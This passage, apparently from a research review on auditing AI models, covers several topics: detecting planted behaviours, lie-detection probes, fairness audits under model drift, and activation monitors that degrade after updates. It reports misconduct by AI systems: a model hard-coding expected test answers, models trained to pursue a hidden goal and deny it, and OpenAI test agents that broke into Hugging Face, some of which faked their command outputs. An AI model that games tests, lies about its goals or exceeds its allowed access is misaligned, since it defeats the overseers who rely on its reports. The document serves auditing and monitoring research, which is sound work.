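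In other cases the agent saw the right clue and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the clue. The agent's model was small, and a stronger investigator might do better with the same tools, so the success rates measure the tools and the agent together.

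### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Karvonen and colleagues suspected that a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by planting the same behaviours by several methods. It used two small open models, with about a billion parameters each, and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

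Most of their methods train a finished model further on new material. In a more realistic one, the researchers rewrote part of the original training data to fit the behaviour and repeated a stage of the training. They could do this with OLMo, one of the two models, because its developers have published all its training data. The researchers also had each altered model write answers and trained a fresh model of the other type on those answers, which is called distillation.

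A model that shows a behaviour more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then gave an activation oracle the difference between each altered model's activations and the original's on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Another language model read the oracle's answers and tried to name the behaviour.

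This succeeded on average 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, 16.3% for the distilled ones, and 10.8% for models with the behaviour built into the original training stage. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are written in an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the activations. Distilled models are trained only on another model's ordinary answers, not on those texts.

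Diluting the training data with unrelated text made some behaviours harder to find and others easier, and the ranking of methods changed from one behaviour to the next. A tool's score on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find another, and weaker evidence of how well it would find a natural one. The oracle also had the unaltered model for comparison. An auditor of a new commercial model may not have an unaltered version, and the tools generally did worse without one. The models were very small and their quirks were trivial, so the exact percentages may not apply to large models.

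The training may also change more than the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a good model organism should remain as capable as the model it came from. Its survey of earlier work covers five properties, and researchers had reported only one of them for the model in Anthropic's game, which was how often it showed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their models for unintended changes, but they warn that faults which emerge gradually in training may be harder to find than the ones in their models. For tools that read only outputs, natural faults may instead be easier to find, because the model may not have been trained to hide them.

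### Queries, access and the size of the detector

An auditor can ask for more access to a model, more queries, or more computing power to analyse the answers. Goyal and colleagues varied all three in simulated audits, where small networks served as auditors, and looked for combinations that did equally well. With such combinations, an auditor could give up some of one resource in exchange for more of another.

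Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. An auditor who simply sends n/2 applications from each group and compares the approval rates p₁ and p₂ will have a typical error of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (n/2)].

The error is 0.10 with 100 applications, as large as the gap itself, and 0.01 with 10,000. Most of it comes from which applications the auditor happened to send, so seeing the model's activations does little to reduce it.

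The experiment followed the same logic, though its trained auditors used the answers more cleverly than by simply averaging them. With moderately large auditor networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input. A bare "approved" looks the same whichever application it belongs to, so outputs alone gave an AUROC of about 0.50. On average across query counts and network sizes, the raw score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05, to about 0.69. The first layer is closest to the input and probably retains details that later layers have lost.

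In this simulation, the dishonest developer handed over real activations from the wrong input. A developer could also try to forge activations that match the right input. Forging them should be harder than changing one word of output, but the experiment did not test this.

### Lies of a familiar kind

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged about 450 statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model gave it under those instructions and answered correctly without them. The auditor was a probe that received the question, the reply and some of the model's internal values, but not the instructions.

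Giving the probes access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised their AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each layer further in added 0.01 or less. More transcripts also helped, but didn't fully make up for having no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98.

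The benefit of access varied by model. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from Mistral, so an auditor of the Mistral model had much more to gain from access. A regulator who based an access requirement on one model could easily require too much or too little for another.

### Lies of a new kind

Average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when Goyal and colleagues applied the finished probes to other kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several of them. In the convincing game, the model is instructed to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another test, it answers a question about biological or computer security incorrectly because the conversation suggests a harmful purpose. On Llama, the probe's AUROC was about 0.8 for the convincing game and 0.49 for the security questions.

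Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. This would explain why the probes did better on the convincing game, where the model is also instructed to mislead, and why more training examples of the original kind slightly reduced their performance on new kinds of lie.

Other researchers have found similar limits. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on but failed to detect lies told to please the user. One probe scored about 0.28 on unfamiliar statements, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind would raise it by 0.108. The second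 figure is an upper bound because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results by training on a much wider range of lies. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. In many, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. Nearly all the transcripts contain enough information to show whether the last answer is a lie.

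They then tested probes on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation. Eight models had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A model that has a particular goal and a model that doesn't can deny it in the same words when asked, but only the first is lying. The probes' AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

This suggests that the drop to 0.67 came at least partly from narrow training data, but the two studies used different lies, so comparing them is inconclusive. Reading activations may also have contributed less than it seems. The researchers compared the probes with a simpler measure, the probability that the model would assign to admitting or denying that it had lied. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for one of the best probes. Oldfield and colleagues similarly found that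 the model's preference between two answers did nearly as well as a trained monitor.

One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions said the user was a business customer. In that setting, a probe caught 94% of its false denials that it had this goal, with 2% false alarms. When the instructions described a user on the free plan, the model still denied the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would have learned almost nothing from the probe.

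### Searching for a fault and checking for one

Sheshadri and colleagues found that looking inside a model seldom helped, while Goyal and colleagues found that using one hidden layer greatly improved lie detection. These results are compatible because the auditors had different tasks. Sheshadri's agent had to identify an unknown behaviour from countless possibilities, with no labelled examples and a limit on how much text it could write. Goyal's probe only had to sort replies into two groups, and had up to 3,000 labelled examples of one kind of lie. Training determined which activations mattered for the probe, whereas the agent had to pick out the relevant features from a noisy list.

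An auditor could in principle use the two methods in turn. Suppose the agent produces ten guesses, one of which is right, and she asks the model about each one. If a probe performed as well as it did on business customers of Bird Labs, it would flag the right guess 94% of the time and raise an average of 0.18 false alarms (9 × 0.02) on the other nine. She would then have one or two suspicions to test instead of ten. But even with the best tool, the agent's list included the right behaviour in only 58% of attempts, so this procedure would succeed in at most about 55%. Nobody has tested this procedure on these models, and a probe might do worse on wrong guesses close to the truth.

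### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Outside investigators rarely work under the conditions of either experiment. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance, on topics such as the agents' instructions, their reasoning and whether they had tried to conceal their actions.

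METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI chose the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds under the same title that they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

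| | Agent looking for a planted behaviour | Probe trained to detect lies | Hugging Face investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify an unknown behaviour | Classify each reply | Answer seven agreed questions |
| New prompts to the model | Unlimited within its budget | None needed | None to the main model |
| Activations | With five of the tools | Up to six layers | None listed |
| Evidence | The model's replies | 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
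| Known right answer | Yes | Yes | No |

The investigators had far more material than the simulated auditors, including the agents' raw chains of thought. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, so the investigators lacked even the usual black-box access, which lets an auditor choose a model's inputs. They could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but they couldn't change its instructions and run it again to see whether it still joined. Tests with planted hints have shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

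Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the incident. METR reports that they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one failed to make clear that another agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and had a misleading description. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that the reading agents had deceived them.

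The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had faked the output of some of their own commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They saw no sign of larger forgeries, though a successful one might leave no sign. To check how complete the records were, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

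OpenAI first offered two days on site and about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice and supplied a much broader set of transcripts. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. The investigators accepted no payment apart from the computing credits. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, when the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when making some drafting decisions.

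OpenAI could set these terms because the investigation was voluntary. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and that the breach did not meet the law's narrow definition, which is based on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

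## A fairness audit repeated after a year

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. Any company that builds a product on a rented language model can face a similar problem. The company sends requests under a model's name, but the provider decides which system handles them, so an audit of the product describes something the company doesn't control. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same fairness audit three times in 13 months to find out how long such an audit stays accurate.

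### One pitch and 216 founders

In each call, a language model acted as a venture capitalist, deciding whether to invest in a start-up and, if so, naming an amount in euros. The main pitch described an AI tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half at a less prestigious university in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each of the 36 names suggested a man or a woman who was White American, Latinx, French, Roma, Han Chinese or Kurdish. Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

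| Date | Models | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Four | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | GPT-4.1 again and five newer models | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | Six, each with the main pitch and five others | 194,400 |

The total is 248,400. Facchini kept the prompt files from both Septembers, and they are byte-for-byte identical, so the prompts cannot account for any change in the answers.

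The main result concerns the preference for elite universities. Facchini chose it because it is large and common to many models, and does not claim that it is unfair. The law does not protect graduates of ordinary universities as a group, and investors may have economic reasons to value an elite degree. The study measures the preference with Cohen's d:

d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts.

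In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### What became of the four models

A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the company promises | Notice it gave |
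|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable models | 3½ months |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (through Together AI) | Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear, since the documents give only the removal date |

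Together AI runs other developers' models on its own computers. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3.1, so an auditor with enough hardware could still run that model. Nobody outside Google can run Gemini 2.0 Flash on their own hardware.

Facchini uses the term "product drift" for this kind of change, in which the provider replaces or removes the model that a name refers to. Requests for the old name can still work afterwards. Since 8 October 2026, for example, a program that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash has received its answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but a company that reads only the answers would not find out.

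GPT-4.1 seems to be a case of version drift, in which the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example with new servers, safety filters or default settings. Facchini had requested a version whose name includes its release date, which marks it as fixed. Yet the extra amount it gave elite founders fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and d fell from 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025 the model also gave founders with French names more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but in 2026 this difference was gone. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

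The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly good. Facchini tested nine effects together, and differences this large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The fall in the elite preference is significant if every call counts as an independent observation. But the calls use only 36 names, and the model treats some names better than others, so another set of names might have given a different result. When Facchini counted each name as one observation, the p-value was 0.084, or 0.585 after correcting for the nine tests. The four-fifths figure therefore describes what this audit measured and may not hold for other founders.

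Nearly all the decline seems to have come from one pair of universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex stayed near €17,000 and Tsinghua's over Harbin stayed below €5,000. Facchini had not planned to compare the pairs, so the comparison needs to be repeated on new data.

The answers alone cannot show what OpenAI changed, or whether it replaced the model without announcing it. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but no document connects such a change to GPT-4.1 in this period.

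### The same preference in the successors

Facchini also compared each original model with its successor. All the models favoured elite founders on every date, but by different amounts.

| Provider | Gap, original | Gap, successor | d, original | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
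| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The gap in euros and d can move in opposite directions. Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less (a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000). OpenAI's gap nearly doubled in euros while its d fell slightly. An auditor who reported only one measure could announce an improvement where another auditor found a deterioration.

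In DeepSeek's successor, the preference also shifted from the amount founders received toward the decision to fund them. The original funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them €30,435 more. The successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. A regulator who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have seen the gap shrink by two thirds, although the total advantage had more than doubled.

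Only DeepSeek's change in the elite preference remains significant after correction for all the comparisons between originals and successors. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day but tested the models in the other three pairs a year apart, so those figures combine the effect of a new model with any effect of time. This matters more to a researcher who wants to know the cause than to a company that still relies on the old audit, since the company faces both effects.

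The preference extended beyond the language-learning pitch. In October 2026, six models judged six pitches, including a bookkeeping tool and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The October test also repeated the main pitch after only five weeks. GPT-4.1's d barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38, which supports the view that its larger change over the year was more than noise. But d rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes are larger than GPT-4.1's over the whole year. Sol's preference had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of its September run, so Facchini regards it as unstable rather than drifting. Facchini cannot tell whether Claude's increase was lasting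 or noise, because each model had only one repeat. If a model varies this much between runs, a single audit is a poor guide to its behavior, even on the day it is done.

### Why the bias can outlast the audit

Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring", which is about where the audited property comes from and who controls the model. A preference that many models share, perhaps because they learned from similar records of past investments, can remain after a provider replaces one of them. The audit still refers to the old model, so a company may have an outdated report about a bias that still exists.

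One remedy would be to audit a whole family of models, including successors as they appear. In this study, such an audit would have correctly predicted that the next model would favour elite founders, but not by how much, nor that DeepSeek's model would do so mainly through which founders it chose to fund.

The data fit this theory but do not test it independently, because Facchini developed it after seeing the results from both Septembers. Only the prediction about the six pitches was in a plan Facchini wrote before collecting the data. The records from 2025 are also incomplete. The software did not store the name of the model that answered, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from that month. The code requested GPT-4.1, but no independent record confirms that GPT-4.1 replied. Facchini also did not check whether people or models associate the 36 names with the intended backgrounds.

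The finding about notice periods is based on documents from the five providers and Together AI. Their contracts don't guarantee that a particular model will stay unchanged. The promised notice periods appear in online documentation, which the companies can edit at any time. Anthropic promises 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

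Facchini stresses that no notice period covers the full year between the first two audits, but an auditor seems to need only enough notice to audit the replacement. Facchini completed the largest of the three audits in two days, so three months could be enough, at least for a company that already has a test and an auditor. Version drift is the harder problem because nobody announces when a new audit becomes necessary, and the company can detect drift only by repeating a test.

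### How many calls a repeat needs

Suppose a lender's model approves 30% of a fixed set of applications, and an auditor wants to know if the rate later falls to 27%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. This chance is the test's power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the number of calls she needs on each date is approximately

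n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With her figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.210 + 0.197) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,550.

With only 500 calls per date, she would miss the fall more than four times out of five. If she repeated the test every week at the 5% level, she should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

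A fairness audit needs more calls because it compares groups. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a three-point change in the gap between men's and women's approval rates. Each group receives half the calls, which doubles the variance of its rate. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances, so it doubles again. With rates near 30%, she needs about 14,200 calls on each date.

The formula also assumes that the calls are independent. If they were, the 5,400 calls per date in Facchini's audit were enough to detect a change of 0.10 in d in the elite preference. With the 36 names as the units, the smallest detectable change was 0.18, which is larger than the measured change of 0.10. More names could have helped determine whether the preference had changed, but more calls with the same names would have done little.

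### Updates that leave the audited property unchanged

An auditor might not need to repeat an audit after every update if they could establish in advance which updates are harmless. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) develop a mathematical theory of how to do this. In their setup, a model's owner plans to replace it and tells the auditor what kind of model will come next, such as a neural network in place of a simple formula. The auditor has a sample of the current model's decisions but does not know how that model works.

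They mainly study statistical parity, the fairness gap from the earlier simulated audits, measured without regard to which group is ahead. An update preserves this property if the new gap is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the old one. For the bank that approved 60% of men and 50% of women, a stricter model that approves 45% and 35% preserves the gap, even though many applicants receive a different answer. A model that approves 50% of men and 60% of women also preserves it, so a regulator who cares about the direction would have to record which group is ahead.

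Ajarra and Basu give the auditor two possible tasks. In weak auditing, she estimates the gap and finds one model of the new kind that reproduces it. In strong auditing, she finds all such models, which they call the prospect class. The owner could then switch to any of them without invalidating the result. An earlier method instead forbade the owner to change the model's answers on a set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this set must be so large that the owner could hardly update the model.

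An auditor who could copy every decision the model makes would also know its gap, so it is natural to compare measuring the gap with learning the whole model. The number of examples needed to learn a model depends on how flexible that kind of model is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of cases that models of this kind can classify in every possible way. For straight lines that separate points on a sheet of paper, the VC dimension is three. There are eight ways to divide three well-placed points into yes and no, and a line can produce any of them.

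An auditor who measures only the gap can ignore some of these differences. Suppose two of the three points are women and one is a man. The eight combinations produce only five gaps between the women's approval rate and the man's: 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Ajarra and Basu define an "SP dimension" that counts only the patterns that matter for statistical parity, and they prove that it never exceeds the VC dimension. Here the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, and the VC dimension is 3. Auditing is therefore easier than learning when many sets of decisions produce the same gap.

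The saving is modest, however. The number of samples for weak auditing grows roughly in proportion to

SP dimension / ε²,

and the formula for learning has the same form with the VC dimension in its place. If the owner will choose from a finite list of models, Ajarra and Basu write that weak auditing takes more samples than learning. If the VC dimension is infinite, their method cannot audit the models at all.

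Much of this difficulty arises because the audit's result must hold for a range of possible future models. An auditor measuring the gap of one model already in use needs only enough decisions from each group, however complicated the model is. The theory is most useful to an owner who updates the model often and would otherwise need a new audit each time.

Ajarra and Basu tested their method on American criminal-justice records and data about school students, with a neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as the replacement. With 1,000 decisions, the estimate of the gap was off by about 0.023 for the criminal-justice data and 0.008 for the students. In the text, they report an error below 0.005 for the models in the prospect class, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Both tests used small models and a limited sample of possible replacements.

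They suggest that the method could later be used to monitor language models continuously. It starts from a description of the planned update, so the provider would have to cooperate. A company that pays to use GPT-4.1 has no such description, much as outsiders cannot confirm that X's live feed matches its published code.

### Three legal approaches

New York City restricts software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prohibits employers from using such a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio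 is 0.979.

The audit requirements set this time limit but do not call for an earlier audit when the model changes. If an employer has enough records from actual use, the auditor must use them instead of test cases, so an experiment like Facchini's would not satisfy the rule. Most of those records may be out of date. If the employer's provider switches models after eleven months, the next audit uses a full year of records, and applications arrive at a steady rate, eleven twelfths of the data will describe the old model.

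The rule is also weakly enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) also describes significant enforcement gaps. In November 2026, Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still listed the city among places with such protections.

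Employers do not have to act on a bad audit result, according to the city guidance cited in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But an amendment to state law, signed in December 2025, expressly allows claims against practices with a discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. An employer who ignores a bad result therefore takes a legal risk under state law.

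The EU AI Act puts more weight on what happens after a sale. Once its high-risk duties apply, Article 72 will require a company that offers a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment, to monitor it throughout its life. After a substantial modification, the system also needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It is less clear whether this applies when the supplier of an underlying model changes it without notice. Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for such changes, so the company may be responsible for monitoring a model without learning when it has changed. These duties would not apply to Facchini's own example, venture screening, because the Act does not list it as high-risk.

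The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

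For the eye-scan system, for example, a plan could allow the makers to retrain the first network for a new scanner if fewer than 6% of the resulting referrals are wrong. The retraining for the Spectralis scanner would have passed, with an error rate of 3.4%. The small trial with a third scanner had an error rate of 9.8%, so it would have failed and the makers would have had to collect more coloured scans.

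| | When a new check is due | If an outside provider changes the model unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | A year after the last audit | The old audit remains valid until the year is over |
| EU AI Act | Continuously, with a new assessment after a substantial modification | The company has to detect the change through its own monitoring |
| FDA change plan | At each planned change, using tests agreed in advance | The manufacturer cannot rely on the plan, because it did not plan the change |

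The FDA's approach comes closest to Ajarra and Basu's theory, since the owner declares the possible changes and the examiner decides in advance which are acceptable. It suits a manufacturer that controls its own model. For rented models, Facchini proposes that providers announce changes, that each announcement trigger a new audit, and that every response identify the version that produced it. These measures would have revealed Google's switch to Gemini 3.8 Flash immediately, but not the change in Claude Fable 5.1, whose responses carried the same version name in September and October. To detect such a change, a company would still have to repeat its own tests or find an auditor with enough access to compare the two versions internally.

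## Monitors and internal comparisons after a model update

An auditor with internal access can compare two versions of a model directly, but the probes attached to the model also need checking. Training fits a probe's weights to one version's activations. After an update, the same request can produce different activations, and the probe still applies its old weights to them.

Suppose a model has only two activations per request, and a probe adds them and flags any total above 0. An update then rotates all the activations a quarter turn anticlockwise.

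| | Activations before | Total before | Activations after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 3) | 4, flagged | (−3, 1) | −2, missed |
| Harmless request | (1, −3) | −2, passed | (3, 1) | 4, flagged |

The probe now gets both requests wrong. A rotation of only 30° would leave the harmful request flagged, with a total of about 2.5, but would raise the harmless request's total to about 0.3 and cause a false alarm. The model's replies might not change if its later layers have adapted to the rotation. The two requests are still as easy to tell apart as before, because a new probe that subtracts the first activation from the second gives the original totals of 4 and −2. But an update can also reshape the activations so that harmful and harmless requests overlap, and then no choice of weights will separate them.

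### Four monitors and twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often updates damage probes in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained four linear probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than merely worded like unsafe ones (the refusal monitor). Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models.

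Some of the updates compressed a model through quantization, which stores its numbers with less precision so that it costs less to run. The others were fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Separate LoRA versions were trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests and to remove personal information from text. QLoRA applies LoRA to an already compressed model.

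| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests with a loss of at least 0.05 | Tests with an AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's own weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The privacy monitor degraded most, losing at least 0.05 in 57% of its tests, compared with 36% for the harmfulness monitor, 21% for the high-stakes monitor and 8% for the refusal monitor. At a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, the privacy monitor's detection rate fell by a median of 14 percentage points and the harmfulness monitor's by 9. These medians include the compressed models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger.

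The privacy monitor was the weakest before any update, and two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to treat personal information differently. But the refusal monitor still worked well even in models given extra refusal training, so training a behaviour does not necessarily degrade the probe that detects it.

Many of the 2,520 tests differed only in the probe's layer or training sample. The tests covered two models and twelve updates, which is enough to make the contrast between compression and fine-tuning convincing, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other models.

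### Repairing a probe without new labels

In 42 of the tests, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Most of the information was still there but in a different place, as in the rotation example.

This makes a cheap repair possible. An engineer runs the same prompts through both versions and fits a map, A, that turns the new activations back into the old ones. The old probe then reads the result:

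score = probe(A × new activations).

In the two-dimensional example, A is a quarter turn clockwise. The approach is similar to repairing the eye-scan system for a new scanner, but it needs no labels, and one map works for every probe that reads the same layer.

In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70, which is a fairly low bar. The privacy monitor far exceeded it, with an AUROC of 0.855 before the update and 0.853 to 0.861 after the repair. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement did not come from the fitting procedure alone. An operator still needs some labelled cases to check whether a repair worked.

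Duan also trained a program to predict the damage before anyone tests the updated model, using facts such as the layer, the kind of update and how clearly the probe had separated its training examples. For a kind of update absent from the program's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model absent from its training, the program was hardly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). Such predictions can help an operator decide which probes to recheck first, but Duan recommends rechecking after any fine-tuning. The new audit that Facchini proposes after every announced update would have to cover the monitors as well as the model.

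### Probes that read angles

Another way to cope with a rotation is to give the probe something that rotation does not affect. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)),

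where u and v are the two lists of activations. In the example, the angle between the harmful and harmless requests is about 143° both before and after the update. The list of angles also has one entry per anchor however large the model is, so a probe can move to an entirely different model without new labels.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original AUROC's margin over guessing, but results varied widely between tasks. AUROC barely changed for predicting the right answers to a set of exam questions, from 0.962 to 0.959, but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 for questions about common misconceptions. For detecting unsafe replies to one set of prompts, it fell from 0.949 to 0.864, even with the probe that had transferred best among other models. Transfer sometimes failed even though a freshly trained probe could still detect the property, so an operator can't assume that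 a probe has transferred safely just because the information is still present in the model.

### Classifiers that read only text

A classifier that reads the text of the prompt and reply does not depend on the model's activations, which can shift after an update. Duan gives Llama Guard and WildGuard as examples and notes that operators can reuse them across models more easily than probes, but did not measure how well they transfer. Text classifiers still need rechecking after an update because the new model may phrase its replies differently or misbehave in ways the classifier was not trained on.

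Text classifiers can't read a model's internal states, so they can't distinguish a true denial of a hidden goal from a false one in the same words. Google found that they can also cost far more to run than probes. An operator could still use a text classifier temporarily while rechecking her probes after an update.

### Finding what changed through shared features

An update may also introduce faults that none of the monitors was built to detect. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training has changed. Researchers hope this is easier than understanding a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training and should change the model less.

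One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions at once. For each input it gives every feature one strength, a, but two directions, one for each version:

old activations ≈ a₁d₁(old) + a₂d₂(old) + …
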